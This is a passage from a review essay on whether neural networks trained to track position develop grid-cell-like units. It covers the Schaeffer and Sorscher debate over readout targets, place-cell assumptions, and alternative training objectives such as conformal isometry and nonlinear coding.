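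The same restriction can produce what look like grid modules, as it did in the 2019 simulations of Sorscher and colleagues. Dordek and colleagues had already extended their model to 50 output cells, each of which had to learn from what the earlier ones left unexplained. The grid spacings fell into two groups, again differing by a factor of about 1.4. The brain recordings that Dordek and colleagues cite show at least five modules.

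Requiring many different maps also weakens the argument for hexagons, because some maps must then use frequencies away from the ring. Three frequencies can then add up to zero without forming an equilateral triangle, for example if a striped pattern includes waves of twice its main frequency. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that the cubic term still favours the equilateral triangle, with a value of 1.63 compared with at most 1.5 for the stripes. In their simulations, many but not all of the maps were hexagonal.

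The assumption about place cells is a separate problem. The hexagons depend on the targets' correlation structure, which *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) describes as a strict constraint on the form place cells can take. Dorrell and Whittington report that plain Gaussians fit recorded place cells better than differences of Gaussians do.

They consider another mismatch more fundamental. Without path integration, models of this kind produce two groups of hexagonal lattices, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, whereas the cells of a real module share one orientation. Symmetry may be part of the reason in a square arena. Turning the arena by 90 degrees leaves it unchanged, but turning a hexagonal lattice by 90 degrees has the same effect as turning it by 30. Any lattice that fits the arena therefore fits equally well when rotated by 30 degrees.

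Nothing in the encoding task favours a shared orientation, and Dorrell and Whittington argue that sharing one makes the code worse. Every cell in an aligned module responds the same way at two positions one lattice step apart, but the responses of cells with rotated lattices could distinguish them. Alignment instead helps with path integration, and recurrent networks that learn both to path-integrate and to reproduce centre-surround targets develop lattices with a shared orientation.

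Hexagonal maps are therefore weak evidence that a network tracks position. Dordek and colleagues' network had hexagonal maps even though it received no information about movement, and Sorscher and colleagues cite it as a counterexample to the idea that grid cells imply path integration. A shared orientation across a whole module is better evidence of position tracking.

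## How far do grid-like units depend on the designer's choices?

Training a network to track position involves dozens of choices, from the readout target to the learning rate, and published papers mostly describe the combinations that produced grid-like units. In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues examined how often other combinations fail to produce them. They concluded that grid-like units result from choices researchers made with grid cells in mind, rather than from the task of path integration itself. Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already predicted when grids would fail to appear. The debate continued into 2023, when it was partly about whether the targets that produce grids resemble real place cells in the brain.

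### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer and colleagues trained every network in their sweep on the usual task of tracking a simulated path through a 2.2 m square arena. They varied the architecture (a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and two other gated designs), the activation function (ReLU, tanh, sigmoid or linear) and the optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into changes to the connections. They also varied the dropout, weight decay, initial connections and random seed, and tried all the common readout targets, each with a suitable measure of error.

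Using simulated place cells also meant choosing the width of each field, the size of any inhibitory surround, the number of fields per cell, and whether all the cells had fields of the same width. Trying every combination would have taken too much computing, so the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid cells. If anything, this made grid cells more common in their sample.

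The researchers counted a network as a successful path integrator if its decoding error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a gridness score above 0.8. They set the gridness threshold this high because units scoring above 0.4, some as high as 1.3, often looked nothing like grid cells. But they also averaged the correlations, as Dordek and colleagues had, which can only raise a score. Overall the test was lenient, since most of these networks had about a thousand units and only one had to pass.

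Most of the roughly 11,000 networks tracked position, but few had even one unit above the threshold. Schaeffer reported that in an earlier version of the sweep, with just over 3,500 networks, 60% encoded position accurately and 7% had possible grid-like cells. The 2022 paper's claim that networks "almost always" learn to encode position is stronger than the 60% figure supports, although the larger final sweep may have had a different success rate.

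The readout target made the biggest difference. Networks trained to output coordinates, a distance and an angle, or plain Gaussian place cells did not develop grids. This agrees with Kanitscheider and Fiete's 2016 result, from a network that had to output coordinates. Cueva and Wei did get lattices from coordinates, but they needed injected noise and a penalty on activity. Schaeffer and colleagues list dropout and weight decay in the settings for their coordinate networks, but no activity penalty. Their result therefore shows that coordinates alone don't produce grids, and leaves open whether coordinates with Cueva and Wei's constraints do.

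Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that the network of Banino and colleagues, which had Gaussian targets, yields no lattice without dropout.

### The target in the papers and the target in the code

Grids appeared when the target was a difference of softmaxes, which balances centre and surround automatically. Schaeffer and colleagues used this target to reproduce the main results of Sorscher and colleagues. They also found that the methods sections of Sorscher and colleagues' papers describe a plain difference of Gaussians, with centre and surround equally high, and that only the code used softmaxes.

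The discrepancy matters because the two targets have opposite effects on whether grids form. ReLU networks trained on the equal-height target formed no grids at any width in the sweep, as Sorscher and colleagues' own theory predicts. Someone who rebuilt the target from the published description would have got no grids and might reasonably have concluded that the theory was wrong.

The theory predicts lattices for a limited range of other height ratios. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed the two widths at values that had worked well and varied the heights. No lattices formed outside the range, as predicted, but most networks inside it scored no better than blurred noise with the negative values set to zero.

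They then searched the range more densely, matching the heights to those the softmaxes produce. Out of 1,086 runs, one scored at least as well as the softmax networks. Its centre was about 3.6 times as high as its surround, near the balanced ratio of 4. Two other runs with identical settings but different random seeds scored poorly.

Only one run in 1,086 matched the softmax networks, but that is a demanding standard, and a run could fall short of it and still contain some grid-like units. The comparison with noise is stronger evidence against the theory. If the theory describes what recurrent networks learn, most networks inside the range should have scored well above noise.

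### Spacing, modules and more realistic targets

Schaeffer and colleagues kept the softmax target to ensure that some networks would develop grids, and varied the width of its centre. The grid spacing increased steadily with this width. Almost every network had a single cluster of spacings, and therefore at most one grid module, whereas rodents have several.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of networks with different target widths and treated each one as a module. The ratios between neighbouring spacings came out closer to 1 than to the brain's value of about 1.4. This result means little by itself, because the ratios depend on how finely one varies the width. But it illustrates their main point about spacing, that the designer sets it through the target. A network of this kind therefore cannot predict the spacing of an animal's grid cells or the ratio between modules.

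They also made the targets more like recorded place cells, which often have several fields of different sizes. Each target cell received one field plus a random number of others, for an average of four. The centres were 6 cm to 1 m wide, and the surrounds were 1.25 to 4.5 times as wide. Networks trained on these targets tracked position as accurately as before, but had no grid cells.

This experiment changed the number of fields and their widths together, but according to the theory, only the widths should matter much. If a cell's fields lie at random positions, adding more of them doesn't favour a new frequency, so the population's favoured wavelength stays the same. Mixing widths blends many favoured wavelengths. The widths also covered a very large range for an arena this size. With a surround twice as wide as the centre, any centre wider than about 34 cm favours waves longer than the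 arena's 2.2 m side, and roughly 70% of the range is above that width. A bump with a width of 1 m in the middle of the floor still has 30% of its peak height in the corners. The experiment therefore shows that uniform targets matter to the result, but not that the more modest variety of sizes an animal might have in a small box would abolish grids.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 that the sweep was entirely consistent with their earlier theory. They argued that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and fail to emerge when it doesn't, so many failures in the sweep don't show that the grids are fragile. They also attributed the poor results with difference-of-Gaussians targets to a normalisation error in the sweep, and maintained that such targets do produce hexagonal grids.

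A year later, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) published the longer of two rejoinders, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They denied accusing anyone of fine-tuning. They said their complaint was that researchers had picked improbable targets that lead to grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of learning to path-integrate. The 2022 paper did list sensitivity to settings and seeds among its main findings, so Sorscher and colleagues had some reason to read it as an accusation of fine-tuning.

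The complaint about presentation has some basis. In the first highlight of their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues attribute grid cells to path integration with nonnegative firing, without mentioning the shape of the target. The brief summary on the same page does include the target's centre-surround shape, but this condition is much less prominent than path integration.

Much of the rejoinder concerns Gaussian targets, which are easier to defend as models of place cells. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply came with code meant to show that these targets do give lattices at suitable settings. The code used an LSTM followed by a separate layer with 50% dropout, a design much closer to that of Banino and colleagues than to the simple recurrent networks of Sorscher's group. The lattices were square, and they disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, lowered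 the learning rate or changed the optimiser, although the network could still track position. The learning-rate comparison is harder to interpret than the others because, according to a caption in the appendix, the higher rate also improved tracking.

Schaeffer and colleagues went back to the simpler network and trained it on Gaussian targets of every width from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm. They compared the resulting maps with blurred noise, the control that Sorscher and colleagues had used against Banino's network. The theory predicts hexagons with ReLU units and squares with tanh units, but in both cases the scores for the predicted pattern were lower than those of nearly all the noise maps. They also cite independent work by Xu and colleagues, who found lattices with Gaussian targets only after adding another training objective.

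The two groups also disagreed about the softmax target. In their 2022 sweep, Schaeffer and colleagues varied the centre width from 8 to 20 cm and found that modest changes could make grids vanish. By their account, the reply showed stable results between 11 and 13 cm, in networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024. When they repeated their sweep with 4,096 units, they again found that grids depended strongly on the width.

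Some of this sensitivity may come from the size of the arena. At a centre width of 20 cm, the theory gives a lattice spacing of about 1.5 m if the surround is twice as wide. The arena then has room for only one and a half repeats, so a low score would be weak evidence of what the network had learned. At 8 cm the spacing is about 60 cm, which fits easily, so any failures near that end of the range need another explanation.

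In another experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the claim that nonnegative activity favours hexagons. They compared tanh with ReLU units in settings that reliably gave hexagonal grids, using three seeds for each. The ReLU networks had higher hexagonal scores, as the theory predicts, but their square scores rose by even more. Many units had visibly square lattices, while others in the same networks had hexagonal ones. Insufficient training is unlikely to explain the square lattices, since these networks trained for 20 times as long as those in the 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues.

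### What can a success rate measure?

Schaeffer and colleagues introduced their sweep as a way to estimate the probability that a network trained on path integration will have grid cells. That probability depends on which networks one chooses to train. If they had trained twice as many on coordinates, the share with grids would have fallen without revealing anything new about networks or brains. Brains did not evolve by random draws from a list of architectures and optimisers, so the 7% in the earlier version does not indicate how likely a brain was to evolve grid cells.

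The sweep's most secure conclusion is that path integration is not sufficient to produce grids, because thousands of networks learned to track position without any high-scoring units. One clear case would establish this, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the percentage of networks that lacked such units. The sweep also makes it hard to dismiss the earlier cases as flukes of one design.

Dorrell and Whittington accept that grids in these models require finely tuned parameters, but call this "clearly not fatal since the brain could simply use these parameters". This is true up to a point. Many biological systems work only within a narrow range, and a theory of them can be correct within that range.

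A reviewer for the journal *eLife* raised a better version of the objection in comments published with Dorrell and Whittington's paper. The reviewer was concerned that modellers such as Sorscher and colleagues were trying to show what grid cells are for while also looking for the parameters that produce grids. A modeller who does both can keep adjusting the parameters until the favoured function produces the expected cells. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they had never found the parameter criticism as damning as Schaeffer and colleagues did. They think it shows only that the theory holds for a limited range of parameters, and that modellers should run parameter sweeps and report the range.

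The reviewer and the authors are mostly discussing different claims. Fine-tuning is no reason to think the brain works some other way, but it does weaken the inference from a successful network to the purpose of grid cells, because the modeller would probably have kept adjusting the network until grids appeared. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* makes a historical version of this point. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from such networks if neuroscientists had not already found them.

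Dependence on the random seed is a more serious problem for the model than dependence on parameters. Natural selection could set the width of a tuning curve, but it cannot give every animal the same lucky initial connections, and grid cells are found consistently across rats. If two-thirds of networks with the right settings really fail, the model is missing something. However, the evidence for this failure rate comes mainly from the difference-of-Gaussians runs, which Sorscher and colleagues say had a normalisation error. Banino and colleagues did not have this problem with seeds, though their units were less convincing as grids.

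Later papers have largely accepted that path integration alone doesn't explain the early results. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) calls the connection between grid cells and path integration in those models weak. Dorrell and Whittington consider it well established that networks learn grid cells when they must path-integrate and encode position under constraints such as nonnegative, low firing rates, but they say it is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary.

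### Which failures did the theory predict?

Sorscher and colleagues' defence explains some of the failures but not all. The table compares the theory's implications with the results Schaeffer and colleagues obtained in simple recurrent networks.

| Readout target | Implication of the theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | No lattice | No grids |
| Plain Gaussian | Lattice only if the arena imposes one | No better than blurred noise |
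| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | No lattice | No grids |
| Difference of Gaussians, suitable heights | Hexagonal lattice with nonnegative activity | Rarely better than noise |
| Difference of softmaxes | Hexagonal lattice with nonnegative activity | Hexagonal and some square lattices, at some widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, mixed widths and several fields | No single favoured spacing | No grids |

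The coordinate result follows quite directly from the theory. Coordinates change steadily across the floor, so the correlation matrix of the targets has only two patterns with any power, a west-to-east ramp and a south-to-north ramp, and neither repeats. The equal-height and mixed-width failures also follow from the frequencies in the targets.

With Gaussian targets, Schaeffer and colleagues could not reproduce the square lattices that Sorscher and colleagues reported in 2019, even across a tenfold range of widths. Either these lattices require something else, such as heavy dropout, or the two groups' setups differ in a way that neither has identified.

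The difference of Gaussians with suitable heights is the best test of the theory, because the theory predicts that grid-like units will form in this case. The failures to produce them count against the theory only if the normalisation error doesn't explain them. The rejoinder repeats the original results without addressing that objection, so the question remains unsettled. Dordek and colleagues' earlier simulations favour the theory, since their simple feedforward model readily produced hexagons from balanced centre-surround inputs, but that model had no recurrent connections to train.

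Schaeffer and colleagues give general reasons for the mismatches. The theory assumes stable activity maps, but before training a unit's activity isn't a stable function of position, because the network hasn't yet learned to add up its movements. The derivation also assumes that different units' maps are uncorrelated, but trained networks, like the brain, contain many units with nearly identical lattices. They estimate that for sufficiently broad target spectra, the theory's optimum for a network of 4,096 units would include hundreds of distinct spacings, whereas rodents have about four to eight modules. They conclude that the theory is at best "occasionally suggestive".

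That verdict seems too harsh for a theory that gets the lattice spacing right and correctly rules out several targets. But these successes don't help Sorscher and colleagues answer the broader criticism. If the target alone is enough to predict whether a network will develop a lattice and how large its spacing will be, then the designer decides the outcome by choosing the target. As the theory gets better at predicting which networks will fail to form grids, more of the explanation for grids shifts from path integration to the target.

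### Do place cells have the required shape?

This matters for neuroscience only if the brain contains something like the required target. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, looked for two of the theory's requirements in recordings of place cells. The first is that the similarity between the population's activity at two positions depends only on the displacement between them, wherever those positions are in the environment. The second is that each cell has an inhibitory surround of the right size.

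There was already reason to doubt that place cells represent all positions uniformly. Their fields cluster near borders, landmarks and rewards, and vary in width, even within a single cell. To measure the departure from uniformity, Schaeffer and colleagues used calcium-imaging data, in which fluorescence indicates when cells are active, from 320 recording sessions. For each session they built a matrix of the correlations in population activity between every pair of positions. If the population were perfectly uniform, the entries along each diagonal would be equal, so they measured the distance from each session's matrix to the nearest matrix with that property.

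For comparison, they sampled from 15,000 artificial place cells of the kind used to train networks, matching the number of cells and positions in each session. The recorded and artificial populations differed significantly in how far they departed from uniformity, both in absolute terms (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵) and relative to the size of the matrix (p ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷). The leading patterns of the matrices from the recorded populations also lacked the periodicity that a lattice requires under the theory.

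The p-values show that real place cells differ from idealised ones, as most neuroscientists would have expected, but they don't measure how irregular place cells can be before grids stop forming. Noise in the recordings could also account for part of the difference. The lack of periodic leading patterns is more relevant, because it concerns the step in the theory that produces the lattice. A direct test would be to train networks on the recorded activity and see whether grids appear.

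Decades of spike recordings from place cells show a bump of activity with no surround, but spike counts cannot go below zero, so inhibition around a field might not appear in them. Sorscher and colleagues later suggested that the target might correspond to the input a place cell receives, including input too weak to make it fire. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined published measurements of the voltage inside place cells from three studies and saw no sign of an inhibitory surround near the cells' fields. They present example traces and no statistical test, so they could have missed a weak surround. But the theory needs the centre and surround to be fairly closely balanced, and a surround that strong should be visible.

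Sorscher and colleagues also suggest that the target represents only the part of a place cell's input that comes from grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no dataset or experimental method that could test this. The proposal is possible, but it bases the account of grid cells on a signal that no one can currently isolate. It is also unclear why the brain would train grid cells to produce a contribution of that shape.

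Room size is another problem for any version of the theory that relies on Gaussian targets. Any lattice these targets produce depends on the arena, so its spacing should change with the room, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real grids keep much the same spacing in familiar environments of different sizes. Hand-wired attractor models avoid this problem because their number of neurons stays the same wherever the animal goes.

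Dorrell and Whittington are not very concerned about fine-tuning, but they call the choice of tuning curve a "more existential threat" because many targets that are more realistic produce no grids in this framework. They say the need for particular tuning curves could be read as a prediction about how place cells and grid cells are related, but that there is currently no evidence that this relationship exists.

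## Which training objectives produce grid modules and place-like units more reliably?

No one has found the centre-surround target in the brain, so several groups have looked for training objectives that produce lattices without it. Most of these objectives constrain the activity of the whole population. They specify how far the activity should shift when the animal takes a step, how a movement should transform it, or how well it should distinguish positions. In the formulas below, v(x) is the list of all the units' activities at position x, and the code is the set of these lists for all positions.

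### Keeping distances in proportion

In *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation* (2018), Gao, Xie and colleagues represented position as a vector and each movement as a matrix that acts on it. Their model also included an early form of a requirement that later papers call conformal isometry:

‖v(x + Δx) − v(x)‖ = s‖Δx‖ + o(‖Δx‖)

The double bars stand for length, and the last term is an error that is negligible for small steps. A small step Δx in any direction across the floor must move the code by s times the step's length.

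Stripes break this rule because walking along a stripe leaves the activity unchanged. Square and hexagonal modules both satisfy it for very small steps but differ for longer ones. In modules of evenly shifted copies built from plain waves, the distance the code moves for a step of a quarter of a wavelength varies with the step's direction by about 5% if the module is square and about 0.1% if it is hexagonal. A rule that treats all directions alike therefore favours hexagons if it applies to more than very small steps.

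Gao and colleagues first imposed the rule as an extra term in the training error. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, built it into the network's update instead. Their simplest version is

v(x + Δx) = v(x) + s Δr B(θ)v(x) / ‖B(θ)v(x)‖

where Δr is the length of the step, θ is its direction, and B(θ) is a learned matrix for that direction. Dividing by the length of B(θ)v(x) makes every step of a given size move the code equally far. They also trained two nonlinear versions, one of them with tanh units.

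The readout target in the 2023 paper was a plain Gaussian with a width of 7 cm, in an arena 1 m on a side. Dorrell and Whittington instead describe this line of models as using difference-of-Gaussians targets. The distinction matters because Schaeffer and colleagues had found no lattices in simple recurrent networks trained with Gaussian targets.

With the normalisation, 82.5% of the units in the linear network and 87.6% in the nonlinear ones scored above 0.37 for gridness, the average threshold Banino and colleagues had used. The mean scores were 0.86 and 0.87. Without the normalisation, the maps were irregular or striped. Tanh units also produced hexagons, although under Sorscher and colleagues' theory they should not favour hexagons over other patterns. Conformal isometry may therefore be a separate route to the hexagonal lattice, but Xu and colleagues also required the readout connections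 to be nonnegative, which could have contributed to the result.

Their mathematical explanation is weaker than their simulations. They argue that the code must repeat along two equally long steps, and that only square and hexagonal lattices do. But a lattice of diamonds does too, such as one whose two shortest steps meet at 75 degrees. They then argue that a hexagonal lattice fits more waves below a given frequency than a square one, and so reproduces the place cells better. This is true if the longest waves in the two lattices are equally long. If the fields are equally far apart, as the previous part of the argument requires, the square lattice fits about 15% more waves than the hexagonal one.

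The designers divided the units into blocks and gave each block its own scaling factor s, so they assumed that separate modules exist. The spacings fell into three clusters, and Xu and colleagues report ratios of 1.37 and 1.31 between neighbouring clusters, close to those in rodents. However, the cluster centres they give (0.47, 0.77 and 1.01) imply a first ratio of 1.64.

Training was also easier than in the usual experiment. The program learned a list of activities for each of 1,600 positions on the floor and the rule for moving between them, so the network did not have to build its maps from a stream of velocities. Once trained, it could still follow a 30-step path accurately.

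Pettersen and colleagues dropped path integration and kept the distance requirement. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the main part of their training error is

E[ exp(−d² / 2σ²) (d − ‖v(x) − v(x′)‖)² ]

where d is the distance between positions x and x′, and E is the average over pairs of positions. The exponential factor makes the rule apply mainly to pairs closer together than about σ. Activities must be nonnegative, the vector v(x) must have length one, and a further term in the summed activity limits the code's capacity.

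The distance requirement produced hexagonal maps with a single spacing, which depends on σ. Dorrell and Whittington show why by calculating the error for codes made of a single frequency. Slow waves hardly change within the region that matters, and fast waves make nearby positions too different, so an intermediate frequency does best. The requirement therefore acts as a band-pass filter, much as a centre-surround target does. It also shares that target's defect, since without path integration the lattices fall into two groups rotated by about 30 degrees. When Pettersen and colleagues added path integration, the units formed one aligned module.

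### One matrix for every movement

Another approach makes path integration part of the definition of the code. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues took it in *Actionable Neural Representations*, where the code must satisfy

v(x + Δx) = W(Δx) v(x) for every x

Each movement Δx has its own matrix of connections, and that matrix must give the right answer wherever the animal starts.

Two units that encode position on a line show how this can work. Suppose their activities at position x are cos(kx) and sin(kx). A step of length Δ then rotates the pair through an angle kΔ, whatever the starting point. Each additional frequency needs its own pair of dimensions, so a population of N units can contain at most about N/2 frequencies if its activity stays bounded. A narrow bump at a single place in a large arena requires many frequencies, so a small population cannot represent position that way and still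 use the same transformation for a given step from every starting point.

The rule allows stripes, squares and many other patterns, so it does not explain hexagons by itself. Dorrell and colleagues also required activity to be nonnegative and limited in size, and they used an objective that favors codes that distinguish positions. Together, these conditions produced hexagonal lattices. Whether they produced one module or several depended on how the objective measured the difference between two positions.

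The separate matrices are a modelling convenience, since a brain can't swap its synapses at every step. Dorrell and Whittington suggest, however, that movement signals could have a similar effect by switching groups of neurons on and off. The matrices also hide how velocity acts on individual units, so these models cannot contain conjunctive cells.

### Why several modules need a nonlinear objective

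Dividing neurons into modules can let them mark many more positions along a line. If each of 30 neurons marks one place, the population can mark 30 positions. If the same neurons instead form three modules of 9, 10 and 11, with one neuron active in each module at a time, the modules repeat every 9, 10 and 11 positions. Because no two of these numbers share a factor greater than 1, the combination of active neurons repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 positions.

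At position 500, the active neurons in the three modules are numbers 5, 0 and 5, the remainders when 500 is divided by 9, 10 and 11. A step to the right moves each module on by one neuron, to 6, 1 and 6, the combination for position 501. Thirty neurons could form about a billion on-off patterns if any combination were allowed, but then no simple rule would update them.

The extra capacity makes the code more sensitive to errors. If the first module shifts from 5 to 6 while the others stay the same, the combination represents position 60. This one-neuron error moves the estimate by 440 positions, whereas the same error in the one-neuron-per-place code would move it by one.

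Using the combinations also requires a nonlinear step. Suppose a downstream cell should fire only at position 500, and gives equal weight to the three neurons active there. Its input is 3 at position 500, 2 at 27 other positions, and 1 at another 242. A threshold between 2 and 3 singles out position 500, but applying a threshold is a nonlinear operation. A purely linear decoder gains nothing from the modules, because weighted sums of the 30 modular neurons can produce only 28 independent maps, two fewer than the one-neuron-per-place code.

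Many training objectives are limited because they reward the code in proportion to how differently it represents two positions. Making an already distinct pair more distinct therefore counts as much as separating two positions that the code represents almost identically. Dorrell and Whittington include objectives based on centre-surround place cells and on matching distances in this class. As far as they know, no model that uses these objectives has produced several modules unless the designer specified them.

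*Actionable Neural Representations* introduced a different objective:

L = ∬ χ(x, x′) exp(−‖v(x) − v(x′)‖² / 2σ²) dp(x) dp(x′)

Here χ sets how much each pair of positions matters, and p is how often the animal visits each position. The σ in this formula is a distance between activity patterns, not across the floor. Once two patterns are much further apart than σ, the exponential is almost zero, and separating them further has almost no effect. Training then concentrates on the pairs that are still easy to confuse.

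In the example, if the one-neuron-per-place code is spread over all 990 positions, each neuron covers 33 of them, so any position is indistinguishable from 32 others and completely different from the rest. With similarity measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical activity, a position's similarities to the other 989 add up to 32 for the place code and about 99 for the modules. The place code therefore does better under a linear objective, even though it can't distinguish the 33 positions that share a neuron. Under the exponential formula, with σ = 0.3, activity vectors of length one and all pairs counted equally, the place code still has a penalty of about 32, but the modules have a penalty of only about 0.8.

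Dorrell and Whittington ran simulations that separate the effect of this objective from that of path integration. All four used nonnegative activity vectors of fixed length and had too few neurons to give each position its own.

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

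The number of neurons matters as much as either of these choices. With more neurons than positions, all four versions produced place cells. The account therefore assumes that the brain has fewer neurons than positions to encode. That seems reasonable for large spaces, since a rat has tens of thousands of grid cells and a field 100 m square contains a million positions at a resolution of 10 cm. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for a 2.2 m box, unless the grid code is adapted to the much larger spaces the animal might have to cover.

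The other model that Dorrell and Whittington credit with several modules is the recurrent network in Schaeffer, Ma and colleagues' *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023). It has no readout target, so the training error applies directly to the network's activity. The error includes the same exponential penalty to separate positions, a conformal isometry term, and a term that limits total activity. The network uses ReLU units, keeps its activity vector at length one, and has connections that depend on the movement. It developed several modules, each with a shared orientation, although its units were not grouped beforehand.

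This result is important because Schaeffer and Fiete, who worked on this model, had also led the criticism of centre-surround targets. They had not argued that trained networks could never have grid cells, and here they helped build one that did. Still, two models are a small sample, and both use the same key objective. Dorrell and Whittington, who judge these models the most successful, also helped design one of them.

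### Predicting the next observation

These models all use an objective about spatial coding. Wang and colleagues, whose model appeared in May 2026, instead trained their network to predict what a simulated animal would sense next, a task that does not explicitly include position.

The animal wandered through the usual 2.2 m square arena. At each step, the network received the animal's speed, how far it had just turned, and 1,024 sensory signals, a random 20% of which were replaced by their average values. It had to predict the complete set of signals at the next step. Wang and colleagues made the signals by blurring noise, with blurring widths of 6 to 12 cm, so each one varied smoothly across the floor.

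Half of the network's 2,048 units received these inputs directly, and the other half were connected only to other units. The network also had several biological constraints. Each unit's outgoing connections were either all excitatory or all inhibitory, a rule known as Dale's law, and 80% of the units were excitatory. Activity could not be negative, noise increased with a unit's firing rate, and the constant offset b in the update formula was fixed at zero.

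After training, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like. Most of the grid-like units received no direct input. They formed a single module with a mean spacing of about 25.6 cm, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not obtain the several modules found in a real animal. Averaging the grid-like units' autocorrelograms left six clear peaks, which would have blurred into a ring if the units' orientations had varied widely.

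These lattices are more convincing in one respect than those of Banino and colleagues: they repeat more than eight times across the arena, so chance alignments of a few fields are less of a concern. But Wang and colleagues did not compare their units with blurred noise, which would be especially useful here because the network's inputs are themselves blurred noise.

The run that produced 58 grid-like units was also well above average. Across ten random seeds, the mean was 30.0 grid-like units, about 1.5% of the network, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The number of place-like units varied far less, with a mean of 299.4 and a standard deviation of 4.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gridness score itself may account for some of the variation in grid-like units.

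They then trained 1,000 networks, using ten values each for the rate at which old activity fades, the amount of noise, and the share of sensory signals masked. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units were more common at higher noise levels and did not appear when masking was heavy. The abstract's claim that the two kinds of code coexist across all 1,000 configurations is stronger than these results support. The sweep also used the looser gridness threshold of 0.1 and only one seed for each combination. Its noise levels ran from 0 to 0.45, while the main network used 0.8, so it did not test small changes to the main network's settings.

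Individual changes to the network had clearer effects. When Wang and colleagues let training adjust the constant offsets, no unit passed the test for grid-like activity, but place-like units still appeared. They think the offsets let the network keep firing rates low without inhibition. Heavy masking also removed the grid-like units, while place-like units spread into the half of the network that had no direct input. When they dropped Dale's law, the number of grid-like units in that half fell from 58 to 3, and the other units there developed stripes or irregular fields.

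Removing the movement signals, by contrast, did not eliminate either kind of unit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network can infer movement from the change between successive observations. The network may therefore still be tracking movement, but this result does not prove it.

One explanation is that the two kinds of unit solve two parts of the task. To fill in missing signals, the network must recognise where it is, and a unit that responds in one small region helps with that. To predict the next observation, it must update its estimate of position as the animal moves, a function usually attributed to grid cells. This explanation fits the effect of masking, since heavier masking makes filling in the signals harder. It does not account for why the units that update position should fire in a hexagonal pattern.

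In a maze of narrow corridors, the network's lattices also broke up into separate patterns, as those of recorded grid cells do. When Wang and colleagues trained the network in two rooms and then removed the wall between them, the separate lattices merged into one as training continued. They predict that the same should happen in animals, and that place fields should stay where they were.

### Does the designer still choose the grid?

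In January 2026, before Wang and colleagues' model appeared, Dorrell and Whittington argued that the literature had largely converged. They described grid cells as the best code for an animal that must track its own movements and distinguish many positions by nonlinear decoding, using a limited number of neurons with low, nonnegative firing rates. Together, these requirements explain hexagonal lattices, modules of cells with shifted copies of the same lattice, and why there are several modules, but they don't explain conjunctive cells.

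The published *eLife* reviews of Dorrell and Whittington's paper are favourable about this framework. One reviewer had never seen the link between nonlinear objectives and several modules presented so clearly. Another thought the paper organised the literature coherently and helped define the next steps.

All three reviewers thought the paper overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells serve path integration, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims. Path integration is hard to isolate in rodents, and one reviewer pointed out that even the experiment on glutamate receptors could be interpreted in other ways. The same reviewer noted that animals can still track their position somewhat in large or three-dimensional spaces, where the grid pattern is disrupted. If the link to path integration is weaker than the paper assumes, a model that derives grids from path integration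 explains less about the brain.

The reviewer also questioned whether modules are as uniform as the theory requires. Recordings show small but consistent differences in orientation and spacing within a module, so perhaps a model should not be rejected because its lattices are imperfectly aligned. Dorrell and Whittington replied that these differences are very different from the 30-degree rotations that appear without path integration, and that Sorscher and colleagues' recurrent networks, which do track position, also show some variation in orientation. This is a good defence of their case against models without path integration, but it doesn't explain the variation.

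The reviewer also raised a more basic objection to the third property, asking whether the need for several modules could come from something else if path integration and efficient coding are enough to produce one. Dorrell and Whittington answered that nonlinear coding is the simplest explanation and that they know of no alternative. The question is still reasonable, because they introduced the nonlinear objective after finding that linear ones failed to produce several modules. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than if they had chosen it for other reasons.

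Much the same criticism applies to the rest of these models. Designers no longer need to give the network a centre-surround target. But in Pettersen and colleagues' model, the width σ sets the lattice spacing, just as the width of the target did before. In Xu and colleagues' model, the hexagons disappear without the normalisation, and the modules follow a division that the researchers imposed. To that extent, designers have moved the choice from the readout target to the loss function or the architecture.

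But the new choices are easier to justify. Whether or not an animal has grid cells, it has obvious reasons to distinguish positions and predict where a step will take it, but no comparable reason to have inhibitory surrounds of a particular size. The nonlinear objective was meant to produce modules, and Dorrell and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that neighbouring modules should also be rotated by small angles relative to each other, which agrees with recordings.

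It is less clear whether conformal isometry needs to be a separate training objective. A code that preserves distances would help an animal judge how far away something is, but the animal could also learn distances from a distorted code. Wang and colleagues suggest that a separate objective might not be necessary, because nearby places look, sound and smell alike, and a network that predicts its observations will tend to give them similar codes.

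Their own model makes the fewest assumptions about space, but it also produces the weakest grids. It has only one module, and the number of grid units varies greatly between seeds. Even in this model, the designers chose how smoothly the sensory signals vary across the floor. If smoother signals increase the 25.6 cm grid spacing, the designers still set the grid's scale, but through the simulated animal's sensory input.

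## Do trained networks use their grid-like units to track position?

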